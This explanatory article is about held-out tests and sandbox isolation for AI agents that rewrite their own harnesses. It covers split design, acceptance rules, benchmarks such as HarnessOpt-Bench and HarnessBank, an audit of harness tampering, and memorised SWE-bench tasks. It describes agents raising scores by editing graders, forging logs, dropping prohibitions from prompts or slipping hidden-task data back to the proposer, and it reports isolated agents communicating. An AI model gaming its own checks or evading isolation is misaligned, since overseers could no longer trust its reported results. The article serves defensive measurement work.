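# Held-out tests for changes an AI agent proposes to its own configuration

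## Why an agent that edits itself needs a test it cannot see

An AI agent is a language model running inside a larger program, called a harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness supplies the instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, stores information the model may use later and decides when a task is over. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, control code and settings. Most of it is text and code, which language models can write, so researchers have begun to let agents revise their own harnesses while the model itself stays the same. A held-out test checks those revisions by using a program to score each changed harness on a fixed set of tasks, hidden from whatever writes the changes.

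In May 2026, Henry Pan described an experiment in which he asked an AI agent to improve a harness for Terminal-Bench, a public collection of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer terminal. Such an agent could write hints about particular tasks into the harness. Those hints can raise the score on the tasks they mention but don't help with any others, so a higher score on those tasks is poor evidence of a better harness. Pan, writing on Hacker News as megadragon9, concluded that an agent can propose a meaningful one-time change, but that continuous self-improvement is "mostly an experiment-systems problem" because the system needs some way to decide which improvements can safely build on one another. He based this conclusion on a couple of weeks of his own trials and says he is not making a benchmark claim.

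### What changes, and what stays fixed

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a harness into four parts. The first manages context by assembling the instructions and shortening the history of a long task until it fits into the model's input. The second controls the run by limiting the number of turns and breaking repetitive loops. The third, the action interface, turns the model's output into shell commands or file edits and trims the results. The fourth, verification and recovery, runs tests before letting the model stop. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs inside different production harnesses, its typical failures depend on the design of the harness rather than the model family, and the amount of text it processes per solved task can vary by a factor of ten.

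A harness change is a proposed edit to any of these parts, kept or discarded as one unit. The proposer is the model that writes the change, either the same model that runs the tasks or a separate one. Each run produces an execution record, a log of the messages, tool calls and outcomes. A grader, either an ordinary program or another model, scores the finished task. The model that runs the tasks and the grader both stay fixed, because if either changed, a difference in score could not be traced to the harness.

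Suppose the agent repairs software bugs. It attempts forty bug reports under its current harness, the grader runs each project's tests on the result, and thirteen fail. The proposer then reads the execution records and looks for causes that several failures share. It has to separate faults of the harness from limits of the model, and Shah and Kathrotia describe how. If the model found the right file and the right fix, but the shell lost its working directory or the edit tool refused the patch's format, the harness is at fault. If every command ran cleanly on every retry and the repair was still wrong, the model lacks some knowledge, and the system should leave the case alone.

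Suppose the shell is at fault. The proposer writes a change that restores the working directory before each command. The changed agent attempts a set of tasks, and the grader scores them. An acceptance rule, fixed in advance, then determines from the old and new scores whether to keep the change or discard it. The next round starts from the resulting harness.

In response to the same thirteen failures, the proposer could instead have added a line to the prompt naming the file containing the seventeenth bug. If the agent then attempts the same forty tasks, this change may well score as high as the shell repair, and the acceptance rule cannot distinguish the two changes.

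### Three sets of tasks

The remedy is to score the change on tasks the proposer has never read. One hidden set is not enough, because a set used to choose the harness can no longer give an unbiased estimate of how well that harness performs. A careful experiment therefore splits its tasks into three sets: one the proposer can read, one for choosing the harness, and one for measuring the chosen harness.

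| Set | When the grader scores it | What the proposer may learn | What the score is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tasks | In every round | Everything: task texts, results, execution records | Finding out why the agent fails |
| Selection set | During the search, for each candidate change | No task texts or execution records; ideally only whether the change stayed | Deciding which changes to keep |
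| Final test set | After the search has ended | Nothing | Estimating how the finished harness does on new tasks of the same kind |

Papers use "held-out" for both hidden sets, the selection set and the final test set, so the reader has to check the procedure to know which one a number comes from. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports gains on a held-out split that its acceptance rule used in every round, which makes the split a selection set. A task in RSI-Bench, an online benchmark, comes closer to a final test set. In it, an agent develops a harness using visible Terminal-Bench tasks and submits it, and a verifier then counts how many of 20 sealed tasks the harness solves. The organisers drew the visible and sealed tasks from one pool, with matching proportions of each category, so that real gains on the visible tasks should carry over to the sealed ones.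 A good result on the sealed tasks is evidence that the harness will do well on other tasks from that pool, but weaker evidence about anything else.

Picking the best of many changes by their scores tends to inflate the winner's score, even when nobody cheats and the proposer has seen none of the hidden tasks. Suppose a harness solves half of all tasks, and a proposer writes twenty useless changes. Each of the twenty resulting harnesses attempts a selection set of 50 tasks. They solve 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks due to chance, so the best of the twenty will solve between 31 and 32 on average. Its selection score would show an improvement from 50% to about 63%. On a final test set, the same harness falls back to 50% on average, because its luck on the selection set does not carry over.

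### How a score rises without an improvement

A prompt line that names the file containing the seventeenth bug fits the harness to the visible tasks, and this can happen without any intent to cheat. A failed run mixes accidents, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real defects in the harness, and a proposer that reflects on a single failure cannot tell them apart. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the usual result is overly specific rules, some against failures that never happened, which accumulate in the instructions until they contradict each other. Hiding the test tasks addresses this because a proposer cannot copy the particulars of a task it has never read. Nobody then has to inspect each change to decide whether it is too specific. The protection depends on how much the hidden tasks differ from the visible ones. If a hidden task comes from the same software project as a visible one,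 a rule about that project's folders will help with both.

A change can fix the failure that prompted it and still do harm elsewhere. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. In their system, an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure, and an outside program replays earlier sessions under each new rule before the rule may become permanent. Over 16 runs, with four models and three families of benchmarks, replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had helped with the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work, so a system that checked only the original failure would have kept it.

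The figure is a share of the rejected rules, not of all the rules the agents proposed. Each round replayed at most five sessions, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure whether a second replay would have given the same verdict, so some of the 211 may be noise. The agent could also look up the replayed sessions, though it could not edit them. The count therefore supports testing a change on more than the failure that prompted it, but the case for hiding the test depends on the separate argument about fitting.

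Hiding the tasks does not protect against luck, as the twenty useless changes showed. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent with the same harness may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a sealed set of 20 tasks, one such accident moves the score by five percentage points. The set needs enough tasks, and enough repeated attempts at each, for a real difference to stand out from random variation. A final test set deals with the luck that remains after selection, because the selected harness is scored again on fresh tasks.

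A change can also raise the score by interfering with the measurement, for instance by altering the grader or forging a log. The remedy is to isolate the test from the agent. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's environment. Secrecy, a large enough number of tasks and isolation can't substitute for one another. With only five tasks, the decision is left largely to chance even if the tasks are perfectly secret, and even five hundred tasks are worthless if the agent can write to the results file.

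### From proof to measurement

The idea that a program should justify a change to itself before making it is older than language models, and its first rigorous version relied on proof rather than a test. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then searches for a program that would carry out the rewrite, along with a proof that running this program now yields more utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Because this comparison accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later, Schmidhuber could show that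 a rewrite with such a proof is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement has no need for hidden tasks. Its proof covers every situation that the axioms describe, so there is no sample of examples for a change to overfit. However, the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limit. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine must also find its proofs within limited time and memory. For agents built on language models, nobody has axioms from which to derive how a trained network will react to a new tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such proofs impossible in practice and give the example of a testing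 tool that works well in one setup but confuses the agent in another.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had by then put an average in the place of the proof. Their "improver" is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some piece of code and returns the best one. A task consists of a first solution s and a function u that scores solutions. For a collection D of tasks, an improver I that calls the language model L receives the score

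û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)),

which is the mean quality of the solutions it turns out. The improver then gets its own code as the thing to improve, with û as the measure of success. In the main experiment the task was to recover a hidden rule about strings of bits from partly mislabelled examples. The score that guided the search came from 20 instances of this problem, and Zelikman and colleagues reported results on 50 others that had played no part in it, an early final test set. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average on these unseen instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell.

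New instances of the same problem are a fairly easy test. Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better improvers, without further changes, on five other problems. It beat the original improver on all five, but the margins varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, and from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to places.

The Darwin Gödel Machine extended the method from a short program to whole coding agents that edit their own code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and in a separate experiment from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The score affects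 only how likely an agent is to become a parent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using a measure calculated across all of an agent's descendants.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs before deciding what to change, and scores on the same benchmark guide selection. The rise to 50% therefore doesn't show by itself whether the agents became more capable in general or only became better fitted to those tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues find that the features their agents invented carry over to other models and benchmarks, which is hard to explain by fitting alone.

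The systems of 2026 tighten the rule for keeping a change. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine had already measured self-modifications. They see their own contribution as adding protected cases that a new rule must not damage, and running the check while the agent is working. Shah and Kathrotia build the check into the goal of the search. They look for the harness with the highest expected success over all the tasks the agent might meet, within a budget for the text it processes. The changed code must also actually run, and the new harness must do no worse than the starting one on a hidden selection set.

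## Keeping the test outside the agent's reach

A stricter acceptance rule helps only if the scores it compares are genuine. To keep them genuine, the system's builder has to decide which programs may read each file and connection, and which may write to them. Enforcing those decisions is harder, because the proposer itself writes and runs code.

### Why an instruction is not enough

The simplest protection is an instruction in the proposer's prompt not to touch the test. Language models follow such instructions most of the time, but a long search gives them many chances to break one. If one harness change in a hundred violates the instruction, by accident or otherwise, the chance of at least one violation over 80 rounds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Such a change is also likely to raise the score, so the acceptance rule will tend to keep it and discard legitimate changes with smaller gains.

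An agent that edits itself could also remove the prohibition, because the prohibition is part of a prompt and the prompt is part of the harness. It could do this simply to shorten the prompt. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the proposer cut an agent's system prompt from seven lines to three, and a checklist for finishing tasks from ten lines to four, to save text.

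Compliance is also laborious to check, because someone has to go through the records of every run to find out whether the model obeyed. An engineer can instead confirm before the first run that a file is absent from the proposer's environment, and the proposer then can't read that file whatever it does.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) combines an instruction against cheating with other safeguards. In Xu's system, the same model on the same harness first solves tasks and then, in a separate session, edits that harness. Every task description in the evaluations ends by forbidding the agent to take answers from published solutions, the original project's own fixes or evaluation files. Xu adds the reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot find them there during the run. A script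 then scans the execution records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents examine whatever it flags. A confirmed case of cheating scores zero, though Xu confirmed none. The ban is still useful because it covers sources that the environment may not control, such as a solution published on the web.

### The environment of HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, builds its whole test environment on this principle. It measures how well a language model can improve another agent's harness. The proposer, called the optimizer, is a language model with its own coding tools. It tries to improve a simple starting harness, the seed, within a fixed budget. The same boundaries would suit an agent that edits itself, provided that it solves tasks and edits its harness in separate sessions, as in Xu's system, so that each session can have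 its own permissions.

HarnessOpt-Bench grew out of VeRO, an earlier system from the same group. Ursekar and colleagues set six requirements for VeRO's infrastructure: it must save every version of the harness, cap the number of evaluations, control permissions, run a given version the same way each time, record runs in detail and show every competing proposer the same information. They report that evaluations were contaminated and spending was unrestricted in an experiment without such controls.

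VeRO enforces its permissions largely through the tools it gives the proposer. Ursekar and colleagues explain that the tool for viewing tasks rejects requests for the final test set, and the tool for running evaluations deducts each run from the budget and stops at the limit. Other rules block edits to tests and evaluation code. In Scale AI's *VeRO* code repository, the evaluator runs the tasks in isolated subprocesses (separate programs). Tool-level protection works only if every tool correctly rejects forbidden requests, and Ursekar and colleagues list leaked answers among the problems VeRO does not control.

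HarnessOpt-Bench takes the protected material out of the proposer's sandbox altogether. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a program can reach only what its operators have provided. One search runs as follows:

1. The proposer edits the harness in its own sandbox, which also contains the search tasks and the results so far. It may read those, but it may write only to the harness, and a few files within the harness stay fixed.
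2. Each version that the proposer saves becomes a candidate. It is a commit in the version-control program Git, a permanent snapshot that later edits leave unchanged.
3. To test a candidate, the proposer names it and some tasks. A trusted evaluation server outside the proposer's sandbox then runs the candidate, using a fresh sandbox without special privileges for each attempt, and scores the results.
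4. Every call to a language model, whether from the proposer or from a candidate, passes through a gateway. It accepts only the models on a list and counts their use against a budget. The credentials for the model providers stay outside the proposer's sandbox.
5. The server returns as much of the result as the rules for that set of tasks allow.
6. The search ends when the proposer nominates a final candidate. Only then does the server run that candidate on the final test set, three times per task.

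Ursekar and colleagues write everything the proposer may not change as θ = (M, E, V), where M stands for the models a candidate may call, E for the environment of each task and V for the grader. The final result is the normalized gain

g = (s(H⁺) − s(H₀)) / (1 − s(H₀)),

where s is the expected score on the final test set, H₀ the seed and H⁺ the nominated harness. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the seed scores 0.341. A nominee that scored 0.67 would have closed half the distance to a perfect score, so g would be 0.5.

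The list of permitted models prevents a candidate from scoring higher by switching to a stronger model. Permanent snapshots tie each score to one version of the code, so the proposer cannot have one harness scored and then nominate an altered one under the same name. They also let an auditor inspect any candidate later, including those the proposer abandoned.

The budget limits both spending and how often the proposer can consult the selection set. It allows the equivalent of four full passes through the search tasks and four through the selection set, and it caps the total text the target model can use. It also caps the number of evaluation requests, which the paper gives as 100 per set in one place and 200 in another. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the median run made only 8 requests but used 82% of its passes.

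Ursekar and colleagues call this design hack-resistant, not hackproof. The proposer cannot reach the final test set or alter the model, environment or grader, but repeated feedback from the same search and selection tasks may still reward tricks that work only on this evaluation. They suggest that future versions slightly vary the tasks, tool behaviour and grader code from run to run.

Isolation can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another during a July cyber evaluation in which agents broke into the company Hugging Face. A team therefore needs to test the isolation before relying on it and watch for breaches while the search runs.

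### Who may read and who may write

The table below extends HarnessOpt-Bench's permissions to a system with a fixed acceptance rule. "Operators" are the people who run the test, and "server" is the trusted evaluation server.

| Item | Who may read it | Who may write it |
|---|---|---|
| Task inputs | Search tasks: the proposer. Hidden tasks: the server, and a candidate harness only while it attempts the task | Operators, before the search |
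| Answers | The grader | Operators, before the search |
| Grader | The server | Operators, before the search |
| Scores | Search tasks: the proposer, task by task. Selection set: the proposer, as a total at most. Final test set: operators, after the search | The server |
| Acceptance rule | Anyone | Operators, before the search |
| Records | Search tasks: the proposer. Hidden tasks: operators and auditors | The server and the gateway, which may add entries but not change old ones |
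| Credentials | The gateway | Operators |
| Budget | The proposer may see what remains | Operators set the limit; the server and the gateway deduct from it |

The first row has an unavoidable exception. A candidate must receive the text of a hidden task to attempt it, and the proposer wrote the candidate's code. During each attempt, the proposer's code and the hidden task are therefore in the same sandbox. Besides keeping the proposer away from the test files, the server must control everything that leaves the candidate's sandbox, including messages, saved files and network traffic.

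The candidate needs the task but not the answer, so the answer can stay with the grader. If the grading tests have to run in the agent's environment, for instance to check files the agent has edited, the server can add them after the agent has stopped, as Xu does.

When the grader is a language model, a candidate effectively has write access to part of the grader's input, because the grader reads the text the candidate produces. The grader must score that text without treating it as instructions. Ursekar and colleagues cite evidence that comparable benchmarks are vulnerable in this way, and HarnessOpt-Bench takes its graders unchanged from the benchmarks it uses.

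The acceptance rule can be public, because a proposer that knows how far a change must raise the score still has to find a change that does so. A proposer that can edit the rule can get a change accepted without any such gain. HarnessOpt-Bench has no acceptance rule during the search, because the proposer decides which versions to build on and which to nominate. VeRO usually picks the version with the best score on the selection set. An agent that installs its own changes needs a rule that runs on the server, because a bad decision affects the harness used in every later round.

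A candidate may keep its own log, which can help the proposer find faults. But the verdict must be based on the server and gateway logs, which record what the candidate did without relying on the candidate's code to report it.

### What each set of tasks reveals

When the server evaluates a harness H on a group of tasks Q, it obtains an average score ŝ and a body of detail φ, consisting of the outcome of each task and the execution records. HarnessOpt-Bench assigns each set a disclosure policy, a fixed function π that determines what the proposer receives:

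- search tasks: π(ŝ, φ) = (ŝ, φ)
- selection set: π(ŝ, φ) = ŝ
- final test set: π(ŝ, φ) = nothing

Ursekar and colleagues divide each benchmark into non-overlapping search, selection and final sets in the proportion 20 to 40 to 40, so most tasks are in the two hidden sets, selection and final. The smallest split has 17 search tasks, 36 selection tasks and 36 final tasks, and the largest has 49, 98 and 99.

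The proposer needs details from the search tasks because a score alone doesn't show why a task failed. In a VeRO trial on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, 41 attempts under the starting harness ended in a crash or a time-out, and a single error in the code that reads the model's tool calls caused 11 of these failures. In two of three runs, the proposer found and fixed this error. Only 3 of the 11 tasks then passed in one run and 1 in the other, while the rest failed for other reasons. The proposer could therefore use the records to find the fault, but not to tell how much the repair would help. Ursekar and colleagues used all 89 tasks for both the search and the reported result, so this trial had no hidden tasks.

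In the 111 runs of HarnessOpt-Bench, proposers relied mainly on the score of each task and requested detailed parts of the execution records only 16 times, in 7 runs. Runs that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.64 on the four benchmarks. The score for each task may already be enough to diagnose where a harness fails, so Ursekar and colleagues do not conclude that diagnosis is unnecessary. Withholding the full records of search tasks might therefore hinder proposers little, but it would not protect anything, because the proposer is allowed to read those tasks anyway.

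A total score on the selection set is enough to compare two harnesses, and it hides which tasks a candidate failed as long as it covers many tasks. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the proposer can request a score on part of the selection set, and a total over one task would reveal that task's result. A server therefore needs to set a minimum size for partial scores or always run the full set. A total also reveals more than a decision to keep or discard, which begins to matter when the same set is used for many rounds.

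In VeRO, the server runs the final test set only twice, once on the starting harness and once on the selected one. HarnessOpt-Bench measures and stores the starting harness's score in advance, so only the selected harness remains to be scored.

Some systems have a hidden final test set but no hidden selection set. In Xu's system, a change to the harness has to pass engineering checks but doesn't have to achieve any particular score. Each change may touch only the harness, must alter more than the notes, and may not add more than a set number of lines. No harness runs on the held-out tasks until the evolution has ended, so those tasks can show whether the finished harness generalizes but cannot stop a harmful change from entering it along the way.

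### Other routes back to the proposer

A disclosure policy covers what the server returns on purpose, but the server can also reveal information about hidden tasks by accident. If a candidate crashes on a hidden task, for instance, the error message may quote part of that task. The proposer still has to learn that its harness is broken, so the server should return a general failure code for hidden tasks and leave the proposer to find the bug without using those tasks. Xu's engineering checks include a suitable test, in which a changed harness has to complete a full task run with a mock model, a stand-in for the real one, before it goes into use. This run needs no hidden task. Running times and amounts of text for single hidden tasks need the same caution, because they vary with the content of the task.

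Many harnesses save notes for later use. If notes from a selection task stayed in the agent's memory, the proposer might read them in the next round, and the task would no longer be hidden. The server therefore has to discard whatever a candidate stores during a hidden run. HarnessOpt-Bench runs each attempt in its own sandbox and discards the sandbox afterward. Ursekar and colleagues give a different reason for this, that leftovers from earlier runs would add noise to the scores, but it also prevents the proposer from reading saved notes. Xu lets the proposer keep notes between rounds on which edits worked. These notes don't compromise the test because the search never uses the held-out tasks.

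With network access, the proposer could look up answers, and text from a hidden task could leave the candidate's sandbox. Xu blocks the proposer's internet access except to a few sites such as package registries, from which programs download standard code. For agents that do research, HarnessOpt-Bench uses a benchmark in which the agent searches a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web. Restricting network access does not help if the model saw the answers in training, so that problem has to be addressed when choosing tasks.

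The people who run the test can also leak information from it into the search. Suppose a team scores a finished harness on the final test set, finds the result disappointing, rewrites the seed and starts a new search. The final test set has then influenced the next harness, even though no data crossed a sandbox boundary. After several restarts, the final test set has become a selection set, because the team is using its scores to choose between harnesses. The team has to decide in advance how often it will use the final test set, log each use and switch to new tasks when it reaches that limit.

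HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the test out of the agent's reach only within a single search. Ursekar and colleagues release the benchmark with the lists that assign each task to its set, and anyone who runs many complete searches sees a final score after each one. A developer can get around the restriction by tuning a proposer on those scores, without breaking the environment's rules.

### A fixed kernel inside the harness

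HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the grader on a separate server. In a self-editing agent, however, code for running evaluations and storing results may be part of the same program as the prompts and tools. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, deal with this by dividing the harness H into two parts that do not overlap:

H = K ∪ X, with K ∩ X = ∅.

The immutable kernel, K, may contain the evaluation code, the bookkeeping, the code that drives the evolution and any interface these parts depend on. The editable surface, X, contains the prompts, stored knowledge, control code and settings. The search covers only harnesses that valid changes to X can produce.

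The division exists to keep comparisons valid. If the scoring code V belongs to the kernel, the acceptance rule compares V(H′) with V(H), so both harnesses are scored on the same scale. If V belongs to the editable surface, a change may replace it with V′. The rule then compares V′(H′) with V(H), and a higher score no longer shows that the new harness is better.

A harmless-looking edit to the scoring code can raise an agent's score without improving the agent. If an agent solves 25 of 50 tasks and runs out of time on 5 others, someone tidying up the code might treat those 5 as missing data instead of failures. The score would rise from 50% (25/50) to about 56% (25/45), although the agent solves the same tasks. The scoring code therefore has to fix in advance how unfinished tasks count, and it has to be stored where a harness change cannot alter it. HarnessOpt-Bench counts every time-out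 as zero.

The damage would last beyond that round. The next round starts from H′, so V′ would score every later candidate, and nobody could compare the new scores with the old ones. The operators should make even a correct repair to the scoring code between searches, and then score the old harness again. Similarly, HarnessOpt-Bench measures a seed's score again when the seed changes.

HarnessBank also divides the work among three components. One agent performs the tasks, and a second, the evolver, diagnoses failures and writes the changes. A deterministic evaluator samples the tasks, scores the runs and computes the statistical tests. The evolver's diagnoses therefore affect only which changes it tries. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the evolver once mistook a limit of the model for a gap in its knowledge and wrote a change to fill it. The target task failed in all 24 attempts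 before the change and all 24 after it, and the evaluator's rule rejected the change.

To catch changes that never take effect in HarnessBank, Luo and colleagues require each change to emit a signal when it runs, and the evaluator logs these signals. The evolver writes the code that emits this signal, so the signal deserves less trust than the score. An incorrect signal could let a change that does nothing pass this check, but the change would still have to raise the score by more than chance would explain.

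HarnessBank decides which changes to keep by testing them on tasks whose records the evolver can read. Only the final test set is hidden. The kernel protects the scoring code from edits, but it does not prevent a change from fitting the visible tasks.

The agent cannot improve anything in a fixed kernel. Xu objects to methods that decide in advance which components are editable, because this leaves no room for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Xu lets the proposer rewrite any file of the harness, but keeps a small execution interface out of its reach, which calls the model, executes commands and records the run. The disagreement is about how much else to fix. Tools and prompts can stay editable without harming the test, but the code that produces the scores and records cannot. File permissions or a separate sandbox have to enforce this division, because declaring files immutable does not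 prevent the agent from changing them.

### An audit of public runs

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for breaches of such boundaries in runs that other groups had published. The runs came from five systems. Four improve agents: ADAS and AFlow, which search for agent designs and workflows in the form of code; the Darwin Gödel Machine; and HyperAgents, which also revises its own method of improvement. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research and doesn't evolve a harness, but its agents edit their own workspaces, and Wang and colleagues include it as a borderline case. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to examine the edits from each iteration and flag apparent tampering.

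| System | Share of iterations with at least one finding | Findings that remained in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | No reconstruction possible |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These rates do not measure how often agents cheat, because Wang and colleagues define tampering by an edit's effect on the code, regardless of the model's intent or whether the edit helped the agent. An edit counts if it violates one of seven obligations, for example that a record must match the event it describes, that a result must carry the right source or that a required set must be complete. An ordinary programming mistake that drops some results from a log can count as tampering, and so can a change that lowers the score.

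The auditor also makes mistakes. To measure them, Wang and colleagues had another model insert pairs of edits into recorded harness changes, with one edit in each pair a violation and the other a harmless counterpart in the same place. Luna found 74.9% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The 6.3% rate is per edit, but the table counts whole iterations, which often contain many edits. If an iteration had ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, the auditor would wrongly flag about 48% of such iterations. Ordinary edits may well cause fewer false alarms than the harmless edits in this test, which were placed where a violation would fit. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the inserted violations, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. Comparisons between the systems are uncertain too, since a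 system that makes larger edits gives the auditor more to flag.

Where the findings occurred is more useful to a designer than how many there were. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, the step that turns a run into a score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording, and in ADAS, 42% concerned execution. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audit confined to one part of the process would miss much of what happens elsewhere. A boundary that protects the grader but leaves the records or the selection of candidates open to edits has the same weakness.

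In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations survived selection by score and were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An audit at the end of a search would have to trace them back through dozens of versions, so the check for forbidden edits should run in every round, before the acceptance rule compares scores.

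## Which tasks and measures the test should contain

A proposer that cannot open the hidden tasks may still have seen much of their content in its search tasks. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this problem in a project to recognise songs in live concert recordings. Each row of the data held a pair of performances, and no pair appeared on both sides of the split. But one performance could belong to several pairs, so the model could train on performances A and B together and then be tested on A paired with C.

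### What has to stay together

A split by row assigns each task to a set separately. A split by group keeps together tasks that share something, such as a repository, a customer or a source document. The right grouping depends on what the score is meant to show. Meiklejohn had to at least keep all copies of one performance together, whatever their file format. To support the stronger claim that the model recognises songs at concerts it has never heard, whole shows had to stay together. Songs from one night share a venue, a mix and a tuning, so a model can score well by recognising the night rather than the song.

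A prompt line explaining how to start the tests of Django, a web framework, can raise a harness's score in the same way, because it helps with every Django task, hidden or not. The line is a real improvement if the agent's users work on Django, but if they work on other software, it raises the score on the hidden Django tasks without helping them.

| What the operators want to know | What must stay in one set |
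|---|---|
| Will the harness handle new requests from the same customers or repositories? | All tasks made from one request; the hidden tasks should also be the newer ones |
| Will it work for customers or repositories it has never served? | Everything from one customer or repository |
| Will it answer questions about new documents? | All questions about one document, including its other versions |
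| Will it cope with a new kind of work? | The whole task family |

Published tests differ in whether they measure performance on unseen repositories or only on new tasks from familiar ones. *PluginRSI* (2026), which improves harnesses through reusable plugins, divides the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from SWE-bench, into 400 visible and 100 hidden ones. Django supplies 181 of the visible tasks and 50 of the hidden ones, and every repository in the hidden set also occurs in the visible set. *PluginRSI* therefore claims only to measure performance on new tasks, not on unseen repositories. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues sampled their 100 SWE-bench cases in proportion to the size of each repository and report no separation by repository, so their gains support the same limited claim. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) does separate repositories,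 using 30 for training and four others for testing.

Putting tasks into larger groups leaves fewer groups. SWE-bench Verified, for example, covers only 12 repositories, and one of them supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. If a hidden set contains four repositories, a change that happens to suit one of them can move the total score, so the operators should also look at the score for each group.

Tasks derived from a common source are easy to overlook. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026), a study of locating bugs, turns 326 reported issues in one project into 5,342 examples, about 16 per issue. It assigns whole issues to each set so that examples with the same error output stay together. A team that creates extra tasks by rewording existing ones also has to keep all versions of a task in the same set. *HarnessForge* (2026) removes duplicates by comparing task identifiers and normalised task texts,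 which catches copies but would miss a thorough paraphrase.

Files computed from hidden tasks should also be kept with those tasks. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 stored feature files and summaries after two failures, one of which was the faulty split. In an agent, the equivalent might be a search index built over all the documents or a list of common errors compiled from all the tasks. Either would bring hidden material into the harness even if the proposer never had access to the test.

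### Tasks the model already knows

Even a perfect split between search tasks and hidden tasks can't keep the hidden tasks out of the model's training data. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public Python repositories, where the bug report, the fix and the discussion are all online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave evidence that models had learned some of these tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the wording, while a judge model rated how much each answer revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix.

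GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during this questioning, so it could have revealed it. A second judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and OpenAI reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models already knew about bug-fixing tasks. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and noted when the model supplied correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

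Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote code, and reworded the bug reports, while keeping the bug and the program's behaviour the same. Three models' pass rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. Renaming caused most of the drop. To check whether the disguise made tasks harder in itself, they applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and that model's pass rate stayed at 17.27%. That is only 19 solved tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result is consistent with the models having relied on familiar names.

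A comparison of two harnesses is partly protected from this, since both use the same model with the same memories. Suppose the model solves a share r of the tasks from memory under either harness and passes a share p of the rest. Its score is

r + (1 − r)p.

If a harness change raises p by 10 points and r is 0.3, the measured gain is 7 points. Exposure hides part of the improvement, but the better harness still scores higher.

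The comparison is unreliable when the change affects r. A proposer might add the instruction "recall how the maintainers fixed this issue", or just put the task's identifier into the prompt. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while p stays at 0.5, the score rises by 5 points without any benefit to users with new bugs. OpenAI's questioning shows that a prompt's wording can bring out such memories, though neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues tested whether a search over harnesses finds wording of this kind. The opposite error is also possible. A change that replaces long file paths with short labels could lose points on familiar repositories without doing harm on unfamiliar ones.

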